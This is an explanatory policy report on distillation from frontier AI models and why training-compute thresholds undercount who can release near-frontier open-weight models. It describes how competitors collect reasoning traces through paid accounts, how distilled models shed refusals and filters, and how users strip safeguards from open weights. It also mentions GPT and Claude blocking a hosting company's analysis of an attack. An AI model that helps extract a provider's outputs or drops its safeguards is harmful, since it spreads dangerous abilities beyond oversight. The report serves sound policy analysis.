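# Distillation from frontier models and the limits of counting AI developers by training compute

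## What a compute-based count of AI developers measures

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Frontier developers, those with the most capable current models, spend very large sums on computation. The number of others that could join them is often estimated by counting the organisations that can afford to spend a similar amount. Distillation may let a developer come close to the frontier for much less. If so, a count based on computing budgets will leave out some organisations that it should include.

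Counting AI developers matters because of how models reach the public. An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts gradually. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, refuse a customer, or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the resulting open-weight model. A developer can't take back published weights because other people have copies, and users can remove safeguards through further training without asking permission.

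One organisation that publishes its model's weights can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose ten organisations can build a model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software, and nine keep it behind a paid service with checks on its use. Once the tenth publishes the weights of an equally able model, anyone who wants that ability can have it. So the number of potential releasers, organisations able to produce a near-frontier model and publish its weights, matters even if most of them are cautious. If each independently had a 5% chance of publishing in a given year, the chance that at least one would publish would be 40% with ten organisations and 79% with thirty. These figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows with the number of organisations, because real organisations copy one another and differ greatly in their willingness to publish.

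### Training compute and the thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For example, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

For language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

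FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token during training. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to correct the model. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training, gives a range of 5 to 8 for this factor and uses 6 as its baseline.

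For example, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule counts only the parameters in use, as the developers' report *Thomson* (2026) does when it applies the European Union's guidance to models of a similar design. Using all 671 billion would give a figure eighteen times too high. The same report gives a second method for cases where the hardware is known, which is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved.

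A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or a forecast treats a model as frontier-level. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set one at 10^26, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) records proposals for international agreements that would forbid training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the EU threshold.

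Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a proxy because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. They call a compute threshold an "initial filter" for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives it the same role but calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk.

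### A forecast of models above the thresholds

A compute-based count treats the number of models or developers above such a threshold as the size of the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this count in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They start with all the computation the world will devote to AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. That rate combines a published forecast of 3.4-fold growth with a historical trend of 6.3-fold growth, giving the forecast three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective. They then assign part of the total to training models for release (40% in 2025 and 2026, 30% in 2027 and 2028) and leave the rest for experiments, serving users and other work.

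The next step divides the training budget among models. Kumar and Manning assume that the year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of it, and they spread the budget over model sizes in the proportions they observed from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of all training compute. Finally their program draws models of each size until the budget for that size runs out, and counts how many exceed each threshold. A thousand repetitions with varied inputs produce a median and a 90% range. The totals are cumulative:

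| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Part of this growth occurs because the threshold is fixed while training runs get larger. When Kumar and Manning instead counted new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, the median stayed at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. This relative threshold is arguably better for questions about the frontier, since a model just above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 may be far behind the leading models.

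The data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models and their training compute. Its list of notable models covers the largest models well but smaller ones poorly, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% range. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unseen data would be.

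Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from investment in the single largest training run, and reached a similar result. Its median is around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios give about 10 and 80. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

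When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. A later Epoch AI list, which appears to stop around the middle of that year, has 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch could not confidently rule out. The count was therefore already within the range forecast for the end of 2025. The list has only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marks the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. The forecast for the end of the year was 3 to 11 models above that threshold.

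Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models in the chart she uses have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The existing estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, so a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP could actually be below the EU's threshold or well above California's. Companies have the true figures, and Ritchie notes that they must compile them for regulators, but they do not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 77 and 24 are good medians for the end of 2026.

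The forecast may be too high. It assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among training runs as they did up to 2023, but OpenAI departed from that pattern with GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the growth of earlier GPT releases would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's first and largest stage of training. Epoch AI attributes the drop from GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into the later stages, and expected training compute to grow again in the next generation. As of September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but companies disclosed almost nothing in this period, so there may have been larger ones.

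### From models to organisations

Both forecasts count models, but organisations decide whether to release them. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers, with eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers, but the ratio could change. A developer that trains one very large model every year from 2025 would add four to the total by the end of 2028, so the same 12 developers could supply much of the growth.

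The ratio also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. For the same reason, it leaves out variants that other firms build on published weights. This is sensible for counting large training runs, but it excludes any organisation that only did further training on somebody else's model.

Kumar and Manning's method implies an upper limit on how many developers can work at the scale of the largest training run. If that run takes half of the year's training budget, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it takes a twentieth, at most twenty can. They expect the number of developers at that scale to rise and weight their inputs accordingly. Because this expectation is an input to the forecast, it is not evidence of how many developers there will be. Epoch AI lists a forecast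 of the number of developers among its priorities for future work.

Even a perfect list of developers above a compute threshold would give the number of organisations that could release a near-frontier model only if no organisation below the threshold could come near the frontier. Kumar and Manning do not claim this. They wanted to know how many models regulators would have to deal with, so they did not need to count efficient models below the threshold, which fall outside the rules. Anyone who reads their forecast as an estimate of who could release a near-frontier model is adding that assumption.

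There is a respectable case for counting AI developers by training compute. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer cannot easily get around a compute threshold, because for a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable model. Methods do improve, and Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives this as one reason why thresholds may need frequent updating, and advises against relying on training compute alone. But an improvement that every developer can adopt doesn't change their order, because a company with fifty times the compute of another also uses the better method and stays ahead.

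Distillation fits this argument less well because it helps developers that are behind more than the leader, which has no stronger outside model to learn from. It also takes little compute compared with the first stage of training. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements made after that stage can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, although further training on examples usually takes about 1% of the first stage's compute. Their figures cover many techniques besides distillation and date from before developers began to spend heavily on the later stages.

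DeepSeek-V3 shows that the assumption can already fail by a wide margin. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts it within about ten percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a general quality score. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than eleven times the figure for DeepSeek-V3. A count with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore leaves out DeepSeek, even though the model's weights are already public. The comparison does not show how much of the reduction in compute came from other firms' models and how much from good engineering. A ten-point gap on a broad score may also hide a larger gap on hard tasks.

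The assumption is hard to test with the existing records. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error that would have moved the model above the EU's threshold. The method itself assumes that performance follows compute, so the list may wrongly include a developer that gets high scores with little compute, unless the developer publishes its training details, as DeepSeek did.

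How many organisations, then, does a compute-based count miss because they can learn from other firms' models?

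## How a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The two ways to do this require different access to the teacher. The original method trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word, so the developer must be able to read those probabilities. The other method trains the student to reproduce text that the teacher generated, which anyone with a paid account can collect. A firm that wants to learn from a competitor's closed model generally has to use text.

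### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative. In their example, an image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of it being a carrot. A student model that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other, which it would not learn from the correct label alone.

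During training, a program computes a loss, a number that measures how far the student's prediction is from the target, and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce it. The usual loss at one position, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give in this form, is the cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ q(w) × log p(w)

Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

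Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The last two columns show the direction and relative size of the change that one training step makes to each word's logit.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Change when matching probabilities | Change when the teacher's text has "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
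| sofa | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| moon | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

With natural logarithms, the loss is −(0.6 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.4), or about 1.12. A perfect match would reduce it to 0.90, the part due to the teacher's uncertainty. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities raises the student's probabilities for both "mat" and "sofa", because both are lower than the teacher's.

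A developer who sees only the teacher's text sees the single word "mat". The target becomes 1 for that word and 0 for the others, so training lowers the student's probability for "sofa", which is already too low. If the teacher completed the sentence many times, it would write "sofa" in 30% of cases and the errors would average out. For this reason, *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, treats the two methods as having the same objective. Training on text is noisier, so the student needs more examples.

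Hinton and his co-authors added two refinements. They divided all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities in the example become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so the unlikely words have more influence. They also included the correct answer where they knew it:

total loss = T² × (cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities) + λ × (cross-entropy with the correct answer)

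The student's probabilities are softened in the same way, but only in the first term. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal by about a factor of T². A fairly small weight λ worked best.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports experiments with distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

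Outsiders generally cannot train a student to match a closed model's token probabilities, because commercial interfaces return text. *SODA* (2026), a study of distillation from closed models, gives GPT-5 and Claude as examples of teachers whose logits outsiders cannot obtain. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the same point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and prefers the name "synthetic data" for what most people now call distillation. Even if an interface returned every probability, the teacher's and student's probabilities often would not line up, because the loss formula assumes a shared vocabulary and different firms' models often split text into different tokens.

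### Training on the teacher's text

To train a model on a stronger model's text outputs, a developer first needs a base model. A base model has finished the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from web pages, books and code, but it has not yet learned to answer questions or use tools.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek used text from R1's development to train six smaller students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek owned the teacher, but a firm with only a paid account could follow the same steps if it could obtain the teacher's working.

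The first step is choosing prompts. For reasoning, the best prompts are problems with answers that a program can check, such as those in competition mathematics and coding. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical dataset has around a million prompts and that finding them is now often the hardest part.

The teacher then answers each prompt, usually several times. The developer wants the teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before each final answer, because the answer alone does little to show the student model how to solve a hard problem. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces, and some providers now hide them.

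The developer then filters the teacher's outputs. DeepSeek kept only correct answers. Where a simple rule could not check an answer, its own DeepSeek-V3 model judged the answer against a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained code blocks or long paragraphs. Filtering can make the examples better than the teacher's usual work, because a teacher that solves a problem only one time in four can still supply a correct solution. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. Mathematics and code made up three quarters of the total.

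Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model to reproduce the example answers token by token, using the loss in the last column of the table above. DeepSeek's students were trained on the full set of examples two or three times. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes these students as having learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's account describes ordinary fine-tuning on text. The students' results therefore apply to firms that can obtain only a model's text, including its reasoning traces.

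The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at tasks and training adjusts it according to their scores. In DeepSeek's version the model writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score is then compared with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on its six students because it wanted to show the effect of distillation alone, but it expected this step to improve them substantially. Lambert describes fine-tuning as the start of a long process that continues with more examples, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning.

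The strongest available teacher is not always the best one. Song and Zheng describe experiments on general text prediction that kept the student's size and amount of training data fixed. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, beyond which they produced worse ones. Lambert reports that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models. This weakens the idea that a firm only needs access to the latest frontier model.

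### Other uses of a teacher

A teacher can also grade a student's attempts. To train a model that scores answers for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers. It ran each comparison four times, shuffled the order of the two answers, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Grading passes on the teacher's judgement but not its phrases, whereas a student fine-tuned on Claude's text can introduce itself as Claude. Lambert doubts that firms use the strongest closed models as graders on a large scale, because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of grades and each one costs money.

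Teacher models also write tasks and ways to check the answers. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 programming problems from two competition websites, but the sites do not publish the hidden tests that decide whether a solution works. So DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate tests, then kept the tests that correct solutions passed and some incorrect ones failed. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes having models write instructions together with code that checks whether an answer follows them.

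Cleaning data may be the least visible use. Alibaba's developers used the previous generation of Qwen models to score documents for quality and sort them by subject. They then reduced the share of online shopping, social media and entertainment pages and increased the share of science and technology pages. The older models also wrote some of the mathematics, code and factual text used to train the new base models. A good deal of distillation can therefore happen before anyone fine-tunes a base model.

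### Learning from the student's own attempts

Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning of the kind described above is on-policy, while fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is off-policy. Thinking Machines Lab compares off-policy training to watching a chess grandmaster, who makes excellent moves but in positions a beginner will rarely reach.

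A model's mistakes affect everything it writes afterwards. Suppose that at each token a student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an error that the teacher would not make. Over 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's examples, the chance of making no such error is about 0.5%. In nearly every long answer, the student would therefore have to continue from text unlike any in the teacher's examples, so it could not have learned from them how to recover. Song and Zheng cite a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the answer's length.

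More text from the teacher does not solve the problem, because the teacher seldom makes the student's mistakes and so seldom writes corrections for them. A developer also cannot simply substitute the teacher's answers for the student's attempts in reinforcement learning. The scores would measure how well the teacher does, but the aim is to find out which of the student's own habits succeed. The student has to write the attempts, and Lambert notes that this takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

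DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to create its fine-tuning examples, but about 101,000 to train R1-Zero, a version that learned by reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on examples. During that training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A firm that buys a teacher's text avoids some of this work, but it still needs its own tasks, scoring programs and chips to train on-policy.

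A teacher's text can still guide on-policy training indirectly. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the developer has to extract useful guidance from the teacher's answers and apply it to answers the current student has written. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, did this with an additional model that learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student received higher scores for answers that resembled the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on ordinary chat questions, with another AI model grading the answers. Everyday conversation is probably one of the easier areas in which to match a frontier model, so this result may not extend to long reasoning problems. The student still had to generate all its own attempts.

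### On-policy distillation inside laboratories

On-policy distillation combines the detailed guidance of a teacher with practice on the student's own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The score for a token is:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student in the earlier example writes "moon". The student gives this word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, so the score is −1.39. If the student writes "mat" instead, the score is +0.41. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, but here an answer of 5,000 tokens gets 5,000 scores, so the student can learn where it went wrong.

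On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reports figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 models for a small model that had already learned from a teacher's text. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which a firm would also need unless it already had a teacher.

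By 2026 many laboratories were using the method for a different purpose, to combine several of their own models. Training one model by reinforcement learning in mathematics, then coding, then other subjects tends to damage the skills it learned first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert for each subject, then combining the experts into one student by on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did the same with more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Zhipu AI used an earlier version of GLM-5 as a teacher to restore skills the model had lost in later training. The teachers in these cases are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model.

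Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on text from the same teachers. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model with 30 billion parameters, trained separate experts in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then measured how much of the experts' improvement each method passed on to one student. On average, on-policy distillation passed on 94% of the improvement and fine-tuning on text passed on 82%. The difference was largest in software engineering (95% against 65%), while in instruction following, fine-tuning on text matched the expert. These teachers were close relatives of the student, so a competitor's model might be a less effective teacher. Still, the experiment suggests that a firm limited to text can get most of the benefit in some areas but loses more in long tasks such as repairing software. Ma and colleagues also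 used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, which matched or exceeded its teachers on five of seven tests.

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can return its probabilities for text the student model generated. A laboratory can get these from its own models, or from an open-weight model that it runs itself. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers compared probabilities over the entire vocabulary, which meant loading the teachers' weights and storing some of their internal calculations. An ordinary customer of a closed model cannot do this. So when a developer's technical report mentions distillation, the teachers may well be the developer's own models rather than a competitor's.

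### The compute cost of distilling DeepSeek-R1

The student that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-32B is a good case for measuring the compute used in distillation because DeepSeek and Alibaba both published the necessary figures. DeepSeek trained it on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.31 billion tokens in total. The student has about 32 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Alibaba reports 18 trillion tokens for the first stage of Qwen2.5's training, and the calculation assumes that the 32B model went through all of them.

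Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, but generating text takes only the two needed to make the prediction. DeepSeek-V3, which helped produce some of the non-reasoning examples, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as does R1.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Share of base model's first training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training of the base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 100% |
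| Fine-tuning, one pass through the examples | 6 × 32 billion × 4.31 billion | 8.3 × 10^20 | 0.02% |
| Fine-tuning, two to three passes | two to three times the above | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 0.05–0.07% |
| Teacher's generation of the examples | 2 × 37 billion × 4.31 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 | 0.01% |

DeepSeek made two or three passes, so 0.05–0.07% is the better figure for what it did. These percentages depend only on the number of tokens in each stage, because the student's size cancels out.

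The figure for the teacher is too low because it covers only the examples that DeepSeek kept. If DeepSeek discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the true figure would be ten times higher, or about 0.1% of the base model's training compute. A rough upper limit can be calculated from the reported 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. At full speed, they would have performed 1.8 × 10^22 operations in that time, or about 0.5% of the base model's training compute. The real number is probably much lower because chips rarely run near full speed when generating text. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, creating the data cost about $10,000.

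Thinking Machines Lab's estimates for a smaller pair of models are similar in scale. The lab estimates that fine-tuning a student with 8 billion parameters on 400,000 examples takes 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and that generating those examples with a teacher of 32 billion parameters takes 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP. When the student is much smaller than its teacher, generating the examples can take more compute than training on them. A customer of a commercial model pays for the generation through the price of the service, so that compute is not included in the customer's own training compute.

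A compute threshold therefore cannot detect the distillation step. The student's total training compute is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP both before and after fine-tuning, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. Even a hundred times as many examples would add only 2.4% per pass, far less than the typical error in outside estimates of training compute. Reinforcement learning uses more compute, but not necessarily enough to take a model over the threshold. The two main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 GPU-hours in total, or at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the same 16-bit speed. Adding that to DeepSeek-V3's initial training would still give less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

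Alibaba used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the base model, then published the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone modify and republish the model. DeepSeek could then add R1's reasoning with less than a hundredth of that compute. A firm that cannot find a suitable open-weight base model has to train one itself, and the compute it uses does show up in a compute-based count.

The quality of the base model also limits the result. DeepSeek's smaller students scored lower than its larger ones on most tests, although all learned from the same examples. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their scores on its main mathematics test did not improve meaningfully, and their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. It saw substantial gains only with base models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek concluded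 that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond existing capabilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

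## Two views of how far distillation lets firms catch up

Fine-tuning a base model on a stronger model's answers takes little compute, but officials and researchers disagree about how much of the stronger model's ability the base model gains. Most of the argument concerns Chinese companies, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. US security agencies see distillation as a main reason these companies stay close to the frontier. Several researchers who train language models think distillation gives a firm a useful start, but that the firm's further progress depends on its own compute, reinforcement learning and engineering.

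### The case that distillation keeps followers close

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports their argument that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap with American ones without the usual spending on compute, electricity and basic research. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation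 the main reason the gap has narrowed. In the same article, two people familiar with Chinese developers dispute this and call distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Building a frontier model takes enormous spending on compute, data and research.
2. The finished model's outputs contain much of what that spending bought, including its methods for working through hard problems.
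3. A follower can collect these outputs in bulk for far less than the original cost.
4. A follower can train its own model on them and gain much of the ability.
5. The leading Chinese firms do this continually, and start again whenever a stronger model appears.

Conclusion: firms with modest compute can stay near the frontier, so a count of organisations with very large training runs is too low.

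The agencies do not discuss counts of AI developers by training compute, but the conclusion about those counts follows if the premises are true. Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), compare a distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a famous dish next door hundreds of times until they can work out the recipe. The owner pays for the meals but not for the years of work behind the dish. To show how expensive that work is in AI, Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. Distillation appeals to firms short of chips because, as a former Alibaba engineer quoted by AsiaOne explains, a Chinese team can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keep it, and train on it repeatedly.

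DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes U.S. agencies calling this figure "misleading" because it excludes the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek got by distillation. If they are right, the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 is similarly incomplete, because it covers the training run but not the compute that other companies spent on the models that produced the data.

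The doubtful premise is that a follower can turn a frontier model's outputs into ability. A large distillation campaign is evidence that a firm badly wanted the outputs, but firms also put great effort into things that turn out to contribute little. Wildeford and Bearman admit that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed". They write that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a firm's existing training and do not always improve the resulting model. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation that wants stronger protection for American models, also admits in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that although Chinese benchmark scores have moved closer to American ones, the scores alone cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike,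 is also more cautious than the unnamed official. Just Security quotes him calling such theft "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress.

A compute-based count could be too low even if the cautious version is correct and distillation does not explain most of China's progress. Some firms may still have used distillation to get near the frontier when their own compute would not have been enough, and the count would miss them.

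Wildeford and Bearman add that the effect may compound. Frontier models now write and debug much of the software used to build new models. A firm that distils a good coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks largely by itself) can use it to generate training data, automate tests and run more experiments. Part of this benefit comes from access and not from distillation, since the firm could get similar help by using the American agent directly, but a distilled agent keeps working after the provider closes the firm's account.

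### What happens to the teacher's safeguards

Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, according to Wildeford and Bearman. The provider of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and account checks around it. A firm that wants examples of coding or tool use asks about those tasks, so the answers it collects contain few refusals for the student model to learn from. The student also lacks the filters and account checks, which stay with the provider.

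Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same argument about protections against bioweapons development and cyberattacks. Anthropic calls illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" these protections, but reports no tests of such models. Whether a student model has such protections depends largely on its developer, who can train it to refuse whatever the developer chooses. For example, Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored subjects.

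Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, distilled or not. More importantly, distillation means that a company can no longer stop its model's abilities from spreading by keeping the weights private. In the earlier example of ten organisations, the one that published its model could have learned the skill from the nine that did not.

A release of this kind may also lead other companies to release riskier models. Wildeford and Bearman point out that several AI companies judge a planned release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. Once a capable model with weak safeguards is public, an American company can release something riskier and still claim that it adds little danger. A simple count of organisations would leave out this effect.

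Weak safeguards also have some benefits. *Open models recap* (Lambert and Brand, July 2026) discusses an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used Zhipu AI's less capable GLM. This is an argument for giving defenders better access to strong models, but it doesn't reduce the risk that attackers will use the same open-weight models.

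### Whether followers are as independent as they look

Wildeford and Bearman think distillation makes Chinese companies look more independent than they are. They compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, and planned badly as a result. They acknowledge that Chinese companies make advances of their own. But they worry that an observer who sees a Chinese model score almost as well as an American one will conclude that its developer could have reached that level alone.

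tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers get from domestic compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States. Their list of American contributions includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training tasks. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that relies on American outputs would then have less to learn from, so today's gap may be a poor guide.

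Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as providers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This could apply to a firm's next model, but not to a model that already exists, because published weights do not get worse when a provider blocks an account.

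Whether to count a firm that relies on distillation therefore depends on the period. It belongs in a count of organisations that could release a near-frontier model this year, because its weights would be as useful to whoever downloads them as those of a firm that doesn't rely on distillation. It belongs in a forecast for 2028 only if it will still have a strong teacher or can do without one by then. Counting firms that share a teacher separately also overstates their independence, since one provider's decision can delay them all.

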